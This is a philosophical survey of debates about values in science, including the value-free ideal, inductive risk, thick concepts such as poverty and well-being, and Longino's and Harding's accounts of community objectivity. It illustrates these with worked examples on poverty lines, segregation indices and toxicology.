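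On the first reading, primatologists removed a bias. Altmann's method favors no conclusion about females, and an observer who was sure that males ran everything would have had no good reason to reject it. Someone who cared nothing about women's equality could also accept the new results, because they came from better records. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould took a similar view of another approach that feminist biologists favored, which explains processes through the interaction of many causes. According to Longino, he said that the approach had nothing to do with gender and was simply good science.

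On the second reading, values did more than correct a mistake. A sampling rule does not determine which behavior is worth recording or which theory should explain it. Donna Haraway and Susan Sperling, whose criticisms Longino reports, argued that even the feminist primatologists had not gone far enough. Hrdy kept the framework of sociobiology, which explains social behavior by natural selection, and gave females the active role that others had reserved for males. The critics thought that this framework made the social relations of capitalism look natural, and that other scientists took Hrdy seriously partly because she kept it.

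The first reading better explains why anyone should believe the new results. If Haraway and Sperling are right that sociobiology suits capitalism, that is a reason to examine its assumptions closely, but it does not show that they are false. Longino largely agrees. She says that when a well-supported theory has harmful social consequences, people have reason to develop an alternative that fits the evidence equally well, not to reject the theory directly. For example, a genetic explanation of racial differences in IQ scores gives someone committed to equality a reason to investigate whether anxiety about performance lowers some people's scores, as the psychologist Claude Steele proposed.

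The second reading better explains why the improvement happened when it did. Nothing had prevented earlier observers from watching the females, but an interest in women's lives helped some primatologists see what others had missed. This is a reason to want people with different values in a field, though it does not make their values part of the evidence.

### Whether values should fill the gap

Intemann uses this distinction to criticize the gap argument itself. Values may cause a scientist to adopt an assumption without giving her a good reason for it. Intemann discusses Carol Korenbrot's criticism of Gregory Pincus, who helped develop the birth control pill. According to Korenbrot, Pincus was so concerned about population growth that he stressed the pill's possible health benefits and played down its risks to women. A colleague with different values might have noticed this. But the colleague's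 values would only have helped to detect the influence of Pincus's values, and the assessment of the pill could still be value-free.

Intemann adds that this version of the argument should not satisfy feminists. If values matter only because different people notice different mistakes, then an anti-feminist contributes as much as a feminist does. The argument also implies that Pincus went wrong by having values, whereas Intemann wants to say that he had the wrong ones and should have cared more about the women who took the pill.

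Feminists might say instead that values can decide between hypotheses when the evidence does not. They might choose woman the gatherer over man the hunter, for example, because women need better stories about their past. Intemann reports the philosopher Susan Haack's objection that this is no reason to think the story is true. Anthropologists also do not have to choose, since they can say that they do not know.

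Intemann argues that the value-free ideal is defeated only if values can be good reasons for background assumptions. Scientists need some assumptions to bridge the logical gap between evidence and hypothesis, but those may all be factual. For example, a claim about what a stone tool cut requires assumptions about how stones wear. Intemann thinks that values could be relevant if a hypothesis had moral content, as claims about disease may, or if the research had partly moral aims. In either case, values would be relevant because of the subject or purpose of the research, not because of the logical gap.

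Justin Biddle (2013), in *State of the field*, argues that if it is impossible or unreasonable to exclude outside influences, anyone who intends to keep doing science must accept them as legitimate. He relies on the modest claim that the available evidence often fails to settle a question, which philosophers call transient underdetermination. His example is the dispute over whether dioxin has a safe dose, as the threshold model holds. He imagines toxicologists who have the same data, half of whom give the threshold model a probability of 0.75 and half 0.25. If they agree about how strongly the data favor one model over the other, their odds before they saw the data must have differed by a factor of nine. Biddle thinks that outside influences best explain such a difference.

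Scientists could avoid these influences by suspending judgment until the evidence is decisive, but Biddle thinks this would hold science back too much. Astronomers accepted that the earth goes around the sun long before they had conclusive evidence. Scientists who believe in a theory also work harder to solve its problems, and he argues that science would slow down if they were as ready to drop a theory as to repair it.

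This reply is too quick to treat influences that scientists cannot avoid as legitimate. Biddle points out that outside influences include having a hangover, which is not a value. If a hangover lowers a scientist's opinion of a hypothesis, its influence is not legitimate, even if nobody can prevent it. He also says that on many accounts of scientific reasoning, scientists can keep moral and political values out of the assessment of theories, even if they cannot keep out every outside influence. His argument is therefore stronger against the idea that science can exclude all outside influences than against value freedom.

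Scientists can also work on a theory without accepting it. Dimarco and Khalifa (2019), in *Inquiry tickets*, propose that values can justify pursuing a question in the short run, while the answers reduce the uncertainty in the long run. An astronomer could have spent years on the Copernican system because she found it promising, while admitting that the evidence was incomplete. Suspending judgment is most problematic when someone must act soon, as with dioxin, because delay may do harm. That possible harm brings back the argument from inductive risk. Biddle's reply has much less force for the origins of hunting, where no one has to act.

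### Political values and epistemic values

Defenders of the value-free ideal often say that scientists should close the gap between evidence and theory with epistemic values such as simplicity. This works only if those values are not themselves political, which Longino questions. She starts with the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's list of what scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency with itself and with other accepted theories, simplicity, breadth of scope, and fruitfulness. She then assembles a rival list from feminist writing about science.

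Both lists include agreement with the data, which Longino calls empirical adequacy. The rest of her list consists of

- novelty, or departure from accepted theories;
- ontological heterogeneity, which means treating different kinds of things as equally real and important;
- mutuality of interaction, or explaining a process by causes that affect one another;
- applicability to human needs;
- diffusion of power, which favors research that does not require rare expertise or expensive equipment.

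Longino says the last two are more useful for choosing what to work on than for judging whether a theory is plausible. She does not claim that women naturally think this way or that feminists must adopt the list. She considers these virtues feminist only insofar as they help reveal how gender works. For instance, biologists who described fertilization as an active sperm acting on a passive egg overlooked how much the egg does. A preference for mutual interaction would have encouraged them to study the egg's role.

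Longino then argues that the familiar virtues can have political effects too. Consistency with accepted theories is a good guide to truth if those theories are true, but if they ignore women, consistency with them helps keep women out of sight. Simplicity can do the same, as when economists treated a household as if it had one set of interests, those of its head, as they often did. This is simpler than describing a husband, wife and children who may want different things, but it hides any conflict between them. Longino says that simplicity would be a reason to prefer such a model only if there were grounds to think the world is simple.

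This argument counts equally against Longino's own list, since a preference for complicated theories leads toward the truth only if the world is complicated. She accepts that neither list works everywhere, but she does not discuss ways of choosing between theories that need neither. For example, if the members of a household share one set of interests, their spending should be the same whether the state pays a benefit to the husband or the wife, and economists can test that. Simplicity also has a better defense in statistics, where a complicated curve may fit accidental errors in the data and so predict new observations badly. But that defense does not justify every preference for theories with fewer kinds of things.

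Daniel Steel rejects the value-free ideal but defends the distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic values. His paper *Epistemic Values and the Argument from Inductive Risk* counts a value as epistemic if it promotes the attainment of truth, whether intrinsically or extrinsically. But some political values may meet this definition. If a commitment to equality led primatologists to watch females and learn something true, it promoted the attainment of truth in that setting. Anderson likewise holds that some moral and social values do more than others to help researchers find significant facts.

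A defender of the ideal could allow scientists to use only intrinsic epistemic values, such as consistency and accuracy, when they accept theories. But these values are often not enough to choose between rival theories, since both can be consistent and fit the data. If the defender also allows extrinsic values, he has to explain why simplicity may count in a theory's favor and equality may not. The best answer is that a value can help people find evidence without being evidence itself. A primatologist who cares about equality may notice more, but a theory about females is no more likely to be true because it pleases her. This answer keeps politics out of the assessment of theories, but it also excludes simplicity wherever nobody can show that simpler theories are more likely to be true.

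## Values in the choice of problems and concepts

A primatologist who studies female baboons because she cares about equality has chosen her subject because of her values. Defenders of the value-free ideal accept this, as Weber did when he held that values determine what is worth knowing. Some critics think that accepting this concedes more than it seems to, because scientists keep deciding what matters long after they have chosen a topic. Others point to the words scientists use to state their findings. For example, an economist who reports that poverty has risen seems both to describe the change and to deplore it.

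### Significant truths

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Philip Kitcher argued that scientists look for significant truths, because most truths are not worth having. Recording the exact distances between the objects in a room, for example, would contribute nothing to science. Kitcher denied that nature alone determines which truths are significant. He compared theories to maps. The map of the London Underground distorts distances and leaves out most streets, but it shows the order of the stations, which is what passengers need. No map could serve every purpose. A map can still be right or wrong about what it shows, so Kitcher's view does not make truth depend on what people want.

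Scientists judge significance throughout their research, which is harder to reconcile with the value-free ideal than a single judgment made before the work starts. A team testing a solvent on rats has to decide whether to examine their nerves as well as their livers, whether to follow their offspring, and whether an unexpected loss of weight deserves another experiment. Each decision depends partly on which harms the team thinks people should care about. Elliott describes a similar problem that Intemann found in climate research. While building a model, researchers may have to accept less accurate predictions of global temperature to predict local rainfall as accurately as possible, so they have to decide which matters more.

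Defenders reply, as Weber did, that values can guide the choice of a question without determining its answer. Ernest Nagel, in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* (1961), added that natural scientists choose their subjects in the same way. In his view, a social scientist who prizes the free market and studies what keeps it going is no less able to be objective than a physiologist who studies what keeps body temperature constant.

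The reply is right about any single question, even one asked late in the research. The climate modelers' priorities affect which of their predictions will be less accurate, but the modelers can measure and report the errors in both. A collection of correct answers can still mislead. A regulator who reads ten sound studies of a solvent's effect on the liver and none of its effect on the nerves may think the solvent is safer than it is. Kitcher's argument is therefore a stronger objection to Lacey's neutrality, which requires science as a whole to serve different values fairly evenly, than to impartiality about which theories to accept.

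### Strauss's objection and Nagel's reply

Leo Strauss, a German émigré who taught political philosophy at the University of Chicago, thought that value freedom failed even as a rule for describing facts. In *Natural Right and History*, Strauss (1949) also complained that social scientists who made no judgments about ends would advise tyrants as readily as free peoples. Weber could have accepted that consequence for the sake of honesty. Strauss's objection about description is harder for him to accept because it implies that his rule would make social scientists worse at describing facts.

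In his best-known example, Strauss said that under Weber's rule a social scientist could describe what concentration camp guards did and analyze their motives but could not call the guards cruel. Every reader would see the cruelty anyway, he argued, so a report meant to be straightforward would be roundabout. He added that a sociologist of art has to tell art from trash, and a sociologist of religion has to tell a mercenary attitude from a sincere one.

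Schliesser, in *Ernest Nagel & Felix Oppenheim Respond to Leo Strauss*, points out that Nagel quoted these passages without the parts that criticize Weber directly, which makes Strauss look more hostile to social science than he was. Strauss argued, without attacking objectivity, that Weber's studies of religion relied on judgments that Weber's own rule prohibited, and that historians who avoid such judgments misdescribe the past.

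Nagel conceded that many descriptions that pass for factual contain value judgments, that separating facts from value judgments is often difficult and inconvenient, and that people value means as well as ends. But he thought Strauss had confused characterizing judgments, which are estimates of how far a case fits a reasonably clear type, with appraising judgments, which express approval or disapproval of the case in light of an ideal.

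Nagel used anemia to illustrate the difference between characterizing and appraising judgments. An anemic animal has too few red blood cells, but no exact number marks the boundary, so a veterinarian has to make a characterizing judgment about whether a particular count is low enough. She makes an appraising judgment if she adds that the condition is bad and someone should treat it. A researcher who makes rats anemic to test a drug also has to judge whether they are anemic, but may be pleased that they are.

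A historian could treat cruelty the same way. She could define a cruel act as one that inflicts severe suffering on a helpless person for pleasure or out of indifference, and show that the guards committed such acts. Strauss would call this the circumlocution he had mocked. But a roundabout description can still be accurate and complete, and readers can see from it exactly what the historian has established. The harder problem for Nagel is whether anyone can write such a definition without relying on a moral sense of what cruelty is.

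### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Philosophers call words like "cruel", "courageous" and "generous" thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate, unlike "good" and "right", which describe very little. Putnam (2002), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argued that no one can split "cruel" into a neutral description and a separate expression of disapproval. The most obvious neutral description, "causing great suffering", fails because surgeons caused great suffering before there were anesthetics, and they were not cruel for that reason. Someone may also be cruel without causing obvious pain, for instance by luring a gifted young person into a life that wastes the gift. To sort such cases, people have to understand what is wrong with cruelty. Yet historians also use the word to explain events, as when they write that a king's cruelty provoked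 a rebellion.

Putnam showed that everyday thick words have no simple neutral synonyms, but researchers can instead choose a criterion that anyone can apply, even if it fits ordinary usage imperfectly. The philosopher John Dupré granted in 2007 that a precise criterion may seem to turn an evaluative term into a descriptive one, but he noted that the precision has a point only because people want to evaluate (the passage appears in Lewens (2025), *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*). For example, doctors define obesity as a body mass index above 30, which anyone can calculate from height and weight, but they chose 30 to identify people whose health is at risk.

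### Mixed claims

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova examines what happens when such terms enter scientific hypotheses. She calls a hypothesis mixed if it makes an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is a mixed hypothesis. Researchers can test it with surveys and measurements of stress hormones, but first they have to decide what well-being is. Some psychologists identify it with a favorable balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, some with satisfaction with one's life, and others with functioning well.

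The problem is separate from inductive risk. Even with complete evidence about commuters' emotions, researchers would not know whether pleasant emotions are what makes a life go well.

A definition also limits what researchers can find. Alexandrova points out that psychologists who measure only satisfaction cannot discover that a constant complainer's life is going well, and those who measure only emotions cannot discover that a tortured artist is flourishing. The choice of a concept in mixed claims can therefore rule out some answers. Defenders of the value-free ideal usually concede less than this when they allow researchers to choose questions on the basis of values.

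### One set of incomes and two poverty lines

Poverty statistics can depend heavily on how poverty is defined. An absolute poverty line is a fixed income, such as the cost of basic food and shelter. A relative line is a fraction of the median income, often 60 percent, so it rises as a country gets richer. Suppose two countries have the same prices and five inhabitants each, and the absolute line is $10,000 a year.

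| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly incomes (thousands of dollars) | 7, 8, 9, 11, 12 | 9, 14, 30, 40, 60 |
| Median income | 9 | 30 |
| People below the absolute line of 10 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Relative line (60 percent of the median) | 5.4 | 18 |
| People below the relative line | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Country A has three times as much poverty as Country B by the absolute line. By the relative line, Country A has none, and two-fifths of the people in Country B are poor. Both comparisons use the same incomes, so more data would not settle which country has more poverty. Economists who prefer the absolute line care mainly about whether people can buy what they need. Those who prefer the relative line think people are also poor if they cannot live as their neighbors do.

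Suppose that every income in Country B doubles. The poorest person now earns $18,000, so nobody is below the absolute line. But the median rises to $60,000 and the relative line to $36,000, so two people are still below that line. Whether growth has reduced poverty depends on the definition. Growth that raises all incomes in the same proportion can never change the relative rate, so an economist who adopts the relative line has decided before studying any country that such growth does not reduce poverty.

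### Whether "as defined by X" keeps a claim neutral

The standard defense of value freedom is to make claims about things like poverty conditional on a definition. An economist can say that poverty, defined as an income below 60 percent of the median, is more common in one country than in another, and leave others to decide whether that is what poverty should mean. Alexandrova reconstructs Nagel as holding that scientists may investigate, for example, what follows if well-being is good functioning, without asserting that it is.

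She objects that someone still has to choose the definition. Using the definition of the community they study would not spare scientists a value judgment, because its members disagree and someone must decide whose view should prevail. Nor could scientists try every definition, because there are too many, including knowledge of God and states of meditation, so they would have to decide which deserve attention. Elliott makes the same objection about measures of national progress. An economist can state exactly how she defines gross domestic product, but she has still chosen it over the United Nations' Human Development Index.

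A defender can answer that this is only another choice of question, which the ideal has always left open to values. This answer works if the scientist chooses only once, but Alexandrova argues that researchers on well-being have to make value judgments repeatedly. Economists who identify well-being with getting what one wants, for example, have to decide which desires count. If everyone in Country B also received free health care worth $2,000 a year, an economist measuring poverty would have to decide whether to count it as income. If it counts, the poorest person has $11,000, and nobody in the original table is below Country B's absolute line. Economists could leave all such decisions to philosophers or elected officials, but Alexandrova thinks this would waste what scientists have learned. Developmental psychologists, for instance, came to regard attachment as crucial to children's well-being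 partly because they knew what institutions had done to orphans.

Another objection is that people drop the qualification when they use the result. A minister who reads that more people have an "income below 60 percent of the median" will announce that poverty has risen. Alexandrova reports that a UK Treasury economist told a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means". The economist had apparently stopped noticing that measuring benefits by what people are willing to pay reflects one view of well-being among several. Nagel himself thought that asking social scientists to state all their value assumptions came close to asking for perfection, since they are unaware of many of these assumptions.

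These objections concern careless use, which researchers can address. Alexandrova recommends checking whether a result holds under each of the main definitions. If it does, readers can ignore the disagreement over definitions. If it does not, as with the two countries, publishing both figures makes it harder for a minister to cite one as the whole truth. She also wants the people affected to help choose the definition, and cites the UK Office for National Statistics, which asked the public between 2010 and 2012 what its measure of national well-being should include. The defense holds in this form, but scientists must do more than add a line to the methods section.

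### When choosing a concept is part of the science

The defense also assumes that researchers choose their concepts before the scientific work begins. Lewens thinks this is often true. Early in the pandemic, Public Health England counted any death after a positive test as a Covid death, to avoid underestimating the toll. It later counted only deaths within 28 days of a positive test. The choice of definition reflected a judgment about which mistake was worse, but once officials had made it, counting the deaths required no further moral judgment about what a Covid death was.

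Lewens finds a counterexample in conservation biology, where scientists argue in their own journals about what a species is. The definition affects assessments of extinction risk. When the International Union for Conservation of Nature began to treat African elephants as two species in 2021, it replaced their single listing of "vulnerable" with "endangered" for one and "critically endangered" for the other.

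His main example is a 2012 paper by Richard Frankham and colleagues, who asked which definition of a species best serves conservation. As people break up habitats, small groups of animals become isolated, and chance differences build up between them. Under one definition, any group with a shared ancestry that biologists can reliably tell apart from others is a species. Conservationists who use it will hesitate to bring in mates from another group, and the isolated animals will inbreed. If the definition is too broad, conservationists may breed animals adapted to different environments, and the offspring may be suited to neither. Frankham's team recommended the definition based on whether animals can interbreed, because it best avoids both dangers.

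Lewens concludes that the value of conserving biodiversity served as a reason for a scientific conclusion, which Douglas's account of values in science does not allow. He points out that working scientists published the paper in a scientific journal, which counts against the objection that it was not science. If "science" covers only what needs purely factual support, the value-free ideal is true by definition and scientists learn nothing from it.

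A better reply separates the paper's factual claims from its recommendation. Whether a definition would lead conservationists to keep small groups apart, and whether those groups would then inbreed, are factual questions, and caring about elephants is not evidence for any answer to them. The claim that biologists should adopt the definition is a recommendation, which needs a value among its premises. Lewens notes that Douglas has recently stated her rule as a ban on using values as evidence for descriptive claims, and his example does not break that rule. The example does refute the broader view that scientists can finish all their evaluative work before research begins.

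### What a fixed definition makes possible

In *Thick Concepts and Impartiality*, Risjord, Khalifa and Millson (2025) defend what remains of the standard reply with a case from American sociology. In the late 1980s Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton analyzed 20 measures of residential segregation and identified five patterns, such as a minority being unevenly spread across neighborhoods or crowded into a small area. They called a group hypersegregated if it scored at least 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, on four of the five. They created the concept for moral reasons, because they thought these patterns did more harm together than each did separately.

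To measure unevenness, they preferred the dissimilarity index,

D = ½ Σ |xᵢ/X − yᵢ/Y|,

where xᵢ/X is the share of a city's minority residents who live in neighborhood i and yᵢ/Y is the share of its white residents who live there. Suppose a city has two neighborhoods, and 90 percent of its Black residents but only 20 percent of its white residents live in the first. Then D is half of 0.7 + 0.7, or 0.7, which means that 70 percent of the Black residents would have to move to match the white distribution.

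In 2004 Rima Wilkes and John Iceland applied the definition to the 2000 census and found that Black residents were hypersegregated in 29 metropolitan areas, Hispanic residents in two, and Asian and Native American residents in none. Risjord and colleagues argue that the moral concerns behind the concept played no part in this result and should not have. If those concerns had changed the numbers, they would have made the count less reliable.

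The cutoff of 0.6 is part of the definition, and a different cutoff might have produced a different count. Someone who thinks segregation is harmless can therefore object to the definition but has no reason to dispute that 29 areas meet it. Similarly, an economist who thinks the relative line measures inequality and not poverty can accept that two of the five people in Country B fall below it, and still deny that they are poor.

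## Objectivity as a property of scientific communities

Some philosophers hold that scientific objectivity belongs to communities and consists mainly in people with different values checking one another's work. For example, people who think segregation is harmless and people who think it is an outrage can check the same count of hypersegregated cities and correct each other's mistakes. On this view, scientists can contribute to objectivity without first giving up their values.

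The sociologist Robert Merton anticipated this view in 1942. He described norms that scientists enforce on one another, such as sharing results, judging claims regardless of who makes them and treating every claim with organized skepticism. He did not assume that scientists were more honest than other people. Karl Popper likewise thought that scientific statements are objective because different people can test them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Helen Longino went further by specifying what a community must be like for its criticism to work.

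### Longino's four conditions

Longino relies on critics with different points of view to find background assumptions that a scientist has not noticed. But criticism does little good if the most powerful group imposes its preferences on everyone else. She therefore requires a community to have public venues for criticism, to respond to criticism, to share public standards, and to give its members equal intellectual authority, which she later called "tempered" equality.

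Suppose a company's toxicologists expose male rats to an industrial solvent for two years, find no significant increase in tumors, and conclude that workers can safely breathe it. They have assumed that these rats would have developed tumors if the solvent could cause them, that females would react as males do, and that cancer is the harm to look for. The toxicologists may all be honest, and none of these assumptions looks political.

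Venues for criticism include journals and conferences. If a company publishes its whole study rather than only its conclusion, a toxicologist elsewhere may recognize the strain of rat it used as one that rarely develops tumors, even when given known carcinogens.

Suppose a journal prints the critic's letter and her colleagues praise it, but they go on using the same strain and citing the study. They have tolerated her dissent without taking it up. Longino requires a community's beliefs to change over time in response to criticism. Lee and Schunn, who summarize Longino's conditions, add that members can also respond with new data and arguments. For example, the company could repeat the experiment with a more sensitive strain, or show that the critic is wrong about the old one.

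The critic also needs standards that her opponents accept. Toxicologists have a rule that animal experiments should include a positive control, a group that receives something known to produce the effect. She can point out that the company had no such group, and the company cannot dismiss this as a matter of taste. Shared standards also limit what a community has to answer. A letter complaining only that the company's owner is greedy gives toxicologists no reason to doubt the tumor counts. People may criticize the standards too, but only by relying on other standards or goals.

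Suppose that women who clean the company's tanks report many miscarriages, and a junior toxicologist asks why nobody has tested pregnant rats. If senior toxicologists ignore her and the cleaners because of their position, the field will keep assuming that testing male rats and counting tumors is enough. This would violate Longino's requirement of equal authority, under which a consensus must not result from political or economic power or from excluding dissenters. The equality is tempered because people's training and past record still matter. A pathologist's opinion of a liver slide counts for more than a cleaner's, but the cleaner may know more about what is happening to her coworkers.

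Longino claims that in a community that meets the conditions, no set of background assumptions will prevail merely because everyone shares it or nobody notices it. She does not claim that criticism will remove every such assumption.

### Values that everyone shares

The difficulty is that people rarely criticize what they all take for granted. Harding (1993) observes in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* that scientific method is fairly good at removing values on which scientists differ, because when several teams repeat an experiment, the effects of one team's values stand out. Values that every team shares don't stand out in this way. If all toxicologists think of the typical worker as a man, ten laboratories can repeat the solvent study on male rats and all get the same result.

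Longino can reply that these toxicologists have violated her conditions by leaving out relevant perspectives. That is correct, but it helps them little, because they do not know which perspectives they lack. Harding's proposal is more practical. She thinks researchers should start from the lives of marginalized people, an idea she traces to Hegel's discussion of master and slave and to Marx's theory of class. People in dominant groups often fail to notice the work that others do for them. Harding cites the sociologist Dorothy Smith, who argued that the better women did the work of caring for bodies and homes, the less men saw it as work.

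A researcher who followed Harding's advice might start with the cleaners instead of the machine operators whose exposure the company records. She would ask how much solvent is in the air inside the tanks, and why the company never measured it. Harding insists that researchers should draw questions, not answers, from marginalized lives, and that anyone can ask those questions, just as Hegel could examine slavery from the slave's position without being a slave. Wylie (2003) goes somewhat further in *Why Standpoint Matters*, arguing that oppressed people may know some things better than privileged people do. The cleaners might know, for example, that respirators fog up in the tanks and that everyone takes them off. Other people can check this by watching them work.

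According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harding's ideal of "strong objectivity" requires people to investigate scientists, their communities and their practices as rigorously as scientists investigate their subject. Harding objects to the usual idea of value-neutral research because she finds it too weak, not too strict. She is not a relativist, and holds that feminist and sexist claims usually conflict just as "the earth is flat" conflicts with "the earth is round". Koskinen, in *Values and Objectivity*, attributes a more demanding version to her, in which a claim is strongly objective only when people have tested and accepted it from many standpoints, possibly all. If "all" is meant literally, few useful findings could meet that standard, since some group can nearly always find a reason to reject a finding.

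The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports two objections: that class, race and gender can hardly matter much to theories in physics, and that research based on standpoints may not produce more reliable theories. The first limits where Harding's advice is useful. There is an obvious reason to start with the cleaners, who breathe the solvent, but it is hard to say whose life a physicist studying atom beams should start from. The second is less damaging, because a way of finding neglected questions can be useful even if it does not guarantee correct answers.

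### Eight senses of objectivity or one

Longino and Harding both use "objectivity" for something other than an individual's freedom from values. Douglas (2013), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, argues that the word has at least eight senses. In each sense, people who call a result objective are telling others to trust it, but for different reasons. She groups the senses by what someone would examine to see whether they apply: how people interact with the world, how an individual reasons, or how a group reaches a result.

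| What to examine | Sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction with the world | Manipulable | Researchers can reliably use the solvent to produce tumors when they need them for another experiment |
| | Convergent | Rat studies and workers' health records, which have different weaknesses, point to the same conclusion |
| Individual reasoning | Detached | A toxicologist does not ignore tumors because she wants the solvent to be safe |
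| | Value-free | She keeps all values out of her reasoning, including concern about the harm her errors may do |
| | Value-neutral | A reviewer takes a balanced position between people who stress jobs and people who stress health |
| Group processes | Procedural | Anyone who applies a fixed counting rule to the slides gets the same total |
| | Concordant | Pathologists who have not conferred classify the slides the same way |
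| | Interactive | Pathologists argue about the doubtful slides until they agree |

Longino's conditions describe the interactive sense of objectivity, one of eight senses that Douglas thinks cannot be reduced to one another. For example, one person working alone can find convergent evidence, while a group can agree on an illusion. A fixed counting rule removes individual judgment, but whoever wrote it had to decide where to put the cutoff. The seven pathologists who reread the dioxin slides settled their disagreements by majority vote, which neither produced concordance nor resolved the disagreements by argument.

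Douglas rejects value-free objectivity as an ideal, as she does in her other work, but she keeps detached objectivity. She also points out that interactive objectivity requires participants competent enough to understand one another, but that high and uniform standards of competence leave a group of similar people, who may share a bias.

The philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene thinks that Douglas has confused the meaning of objectivity with ways of recognizing or achieving it. Koskinen cites him as a rare recent defender of objectivity as faithfulness to facts. In his view, a report is objective if the person making it has not distorted it by adding anything that does not come from the thing it describes. If two newspapers with opposing politics give the same account of a demonstration, their agreement is a sign that neither has distorted it, as fever is a sign of infection, but "objective"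 does not mean "agreed upon".

This explains better than Douglas's appeal to trust does why her senses of objectivity belong together. People trust a friend who keeps her promises, but they don't call her objective for it. Agreement between independent methods matters because the methods are unlikely to distort the result in the same way. But toxicologists cannot compare their report with the solvent except through observation, so in practice they still need the signs that Douglas lists.

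Koskinen takes a position between the two. She holds that calling something objective means that people can safely rely on it, because someone has effectively reduced the important risks of error that come from human failings. If a faulty scale spoils an experiment, by contrast, the result is wrong, but nobody says that it lacks objectivity. She reports that Ian Hacking and Matthew Brown would prefer to drop the word "objectivity".

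Hoyningen-Huene's distinction affects how to judge Longino's account. If criticism is a means to objectivity, people can ask how well it works. That question would make no sense if meeting Longino's conditions made a community objective by definition.

### Shared conventions about error

Torsten Wilholt gives a different reason for looking at communities. In *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness* (2015), he argues that a single researcher cannot simply work out which method is most reliable and use it, because "most reliable" has no single meaning. He imagines giving a rapid HIV test to all 80 million people in Germany, of whom about 40,000 have the virus. The test detects every infection but wrongly gives a positive result to 0.3 percent of healthy people, or 239,880 people, so it is correct 99.70 percent of the time. A fake test that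 always gives a negative result would miss all 40,000 infections but make no other mistakes. It would be correct 99.95 percent of the time, which makes it more reliable overall than the real test even though it is useless.

Wilholt concludes that people have to judge a method by three quantities: how reliable its positive results are, how reliable its negative results are, and its power, or how often it gives a definite result for a given amount of effort. In the HIV example, a negative result from the real test is always right, but only about one positive result in seven is. Improving one quantity usually makes another worse unless researchers spend more. Large randomized trials, for instance, are more reliable than studies that only observe patients, but produce fewer results for the same money. As with inductive risk generally, the right balance depends on value judgments, and researchers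 disagree about them. Wilholt had already argued in *Die Objektivität der Wissenschaften als soziales Phänomen* (2009) that no universal principle supplies a neutral balance.

If every toxicologist chose her own balance between false positives and false negatives, a colleague who read that a solvent had "no significant effect" would have to guess her values to interpret the result. Shared conventions remove the need to guess. Wilholt's examples include the 5 percent significance level, the rule about positive controls, and the requirement that medical researchers publicly register a trial before it starts, which makes it harder for unwelcome results to disappear. Researchers do not have to endorse the value judgments behind these conventions, but they have to act as if they did. Such conventions matter more as research teams grow. One 2008 article about a detector at the Large Hadron Collider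 lists 2,926 authors, and no reader could assess the character of each.

Wilholt compares the conventions to solutions of a coordination problem, where it matters more that everyone follows the same rule than which rule it is. He adds that they are only partly like this, because a community is also trying to strike the right balance between errors, and the choice of rule affects that balance. For example, some German plant biotechnologists suggested that every study of how genetically modified plants affect the environment should start from a causal hypothesis. Researchers who followed this rule would report fewer accidental correlations as dangers, but they would also miss more real dangers that nobody had thought of.

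A convention can therefore help researchers understand one another's results while leading all of them to overlook the same harm. *The Limits of Conventional Justification* argues that such conventions are only provisionally justified and should remain open to empirical criticism. It also argues that industry may obstruct improvements to a convention that suits it. Wilholt's conventions thus need something like Longino's conditions, so that people harmed by a rule can get it changed.

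### When an open community is wrong

A community could meet all of Longino's conditions and still reach a false conclusion. The toxicologists could test both sexes and several strains, study pregnant rats, listen to the cleaners, and still miss a disease the solvent causes only in humans. Longino says that her conditions allow a consensus "to qualify as knowledge", which is awkward here because people do not ordinarily say that someone knew something false.

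She would lose little by giving up the word "knowledge" here. No method guarantees the truth, and it is enough for her if communities that meet the conditions make fewer mistakes or correct them sooner. Whether they do is an empirical question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research on the benefits of diverse opinions in her support, but also expresses doubt that making science more democratic leads to better theories.

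Psychology is a mixed test of Longino's conditions. Psychologists had journals, peer review and an agreed significance level, yet many published findings failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. One reason was that journals rarely printed studies that found no effect, so much contrary evidence went unpublished. Some journals have since begun to accept studies based on their question and design, before anyone has collected the data. Arguably, psychologists lacked an effective venue for one kind of criticism and then created it, as Longino would recommend. But it is easy to find an unmet condition once a failure is known. A fairer test would be to grade several fields by her conditions first and then check which of their findings held up.

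### Dissent in bad faith

Openness to criticism can also do harm. *Inclusion and Objectivity* (Levisohn, 2001) opens with Thabo Mbeki, who publicly questioned the cause of AIDS while he was president of South Africa, during the country's epidemic. Mbeki drew attention to a few researchers who rejected the mainstream scientific view of HIV's role. If a community must include dissenters, it may seem to owe these researchers a permanent hearing, even though their views could keep patients from getting treatment.

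Under Longino's conditions, scientists owed the AIDS dissidents an answer but did not have to keep repeating it. She says that equality does not give everyone equal authority on every matter regardless of training or past record. The dissidents included researchers, so lack of training may not exclude them, but a record of failed objections can reduce the attention they deserve. It is also reasonable to expect critics to respond to criticism. A dissident who keeps repeating an objection without addressing the answers to it is no longer taking part in the exchange that the conditions are supposed to protect.

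One objection to Longino's account is that its duty of inclusion seems to favor admitting people with pernicious values, such as racists, because they would add to the diversity of opinion. But a scientist who dismisses colleagues because of their race violates the equality that the account also requires. If he instead finds a real error in someone's statistics, it is an error whatever his motives, and the community can correct it without adopting his politics.

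Organized doubt is harder to deal with. Tobacco companies paid for research and publicity that made the link between smoking and lung cancer look less certain than it was. The solvent's manufacturer could likewise hire ten consultants to criticize every study that finds harm. Each might have a doctorate, publish in a reputable journal and appeal to an accepted standard. Answering them would take toxicologists away from other work, and a regulator might wait to act until the argument was over.

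Excluding people for bad faith would be a poor remedy, because motives are hard to prove and a paid critic may be right. Longino's ban on consensus through economic power suggests a better remedy. Ten consultants working for one company do not amount to ten independent perspectives, so their number should add little weight. Wilholt's conventions also help, because if the consultants insist on a 0.1 percent significance level for studies that find harm but accept 5 percent for studies that favor the company, others can show that they have departed from the convention. A regulator who considers the consequences of delay does not have to wait for unanimity.

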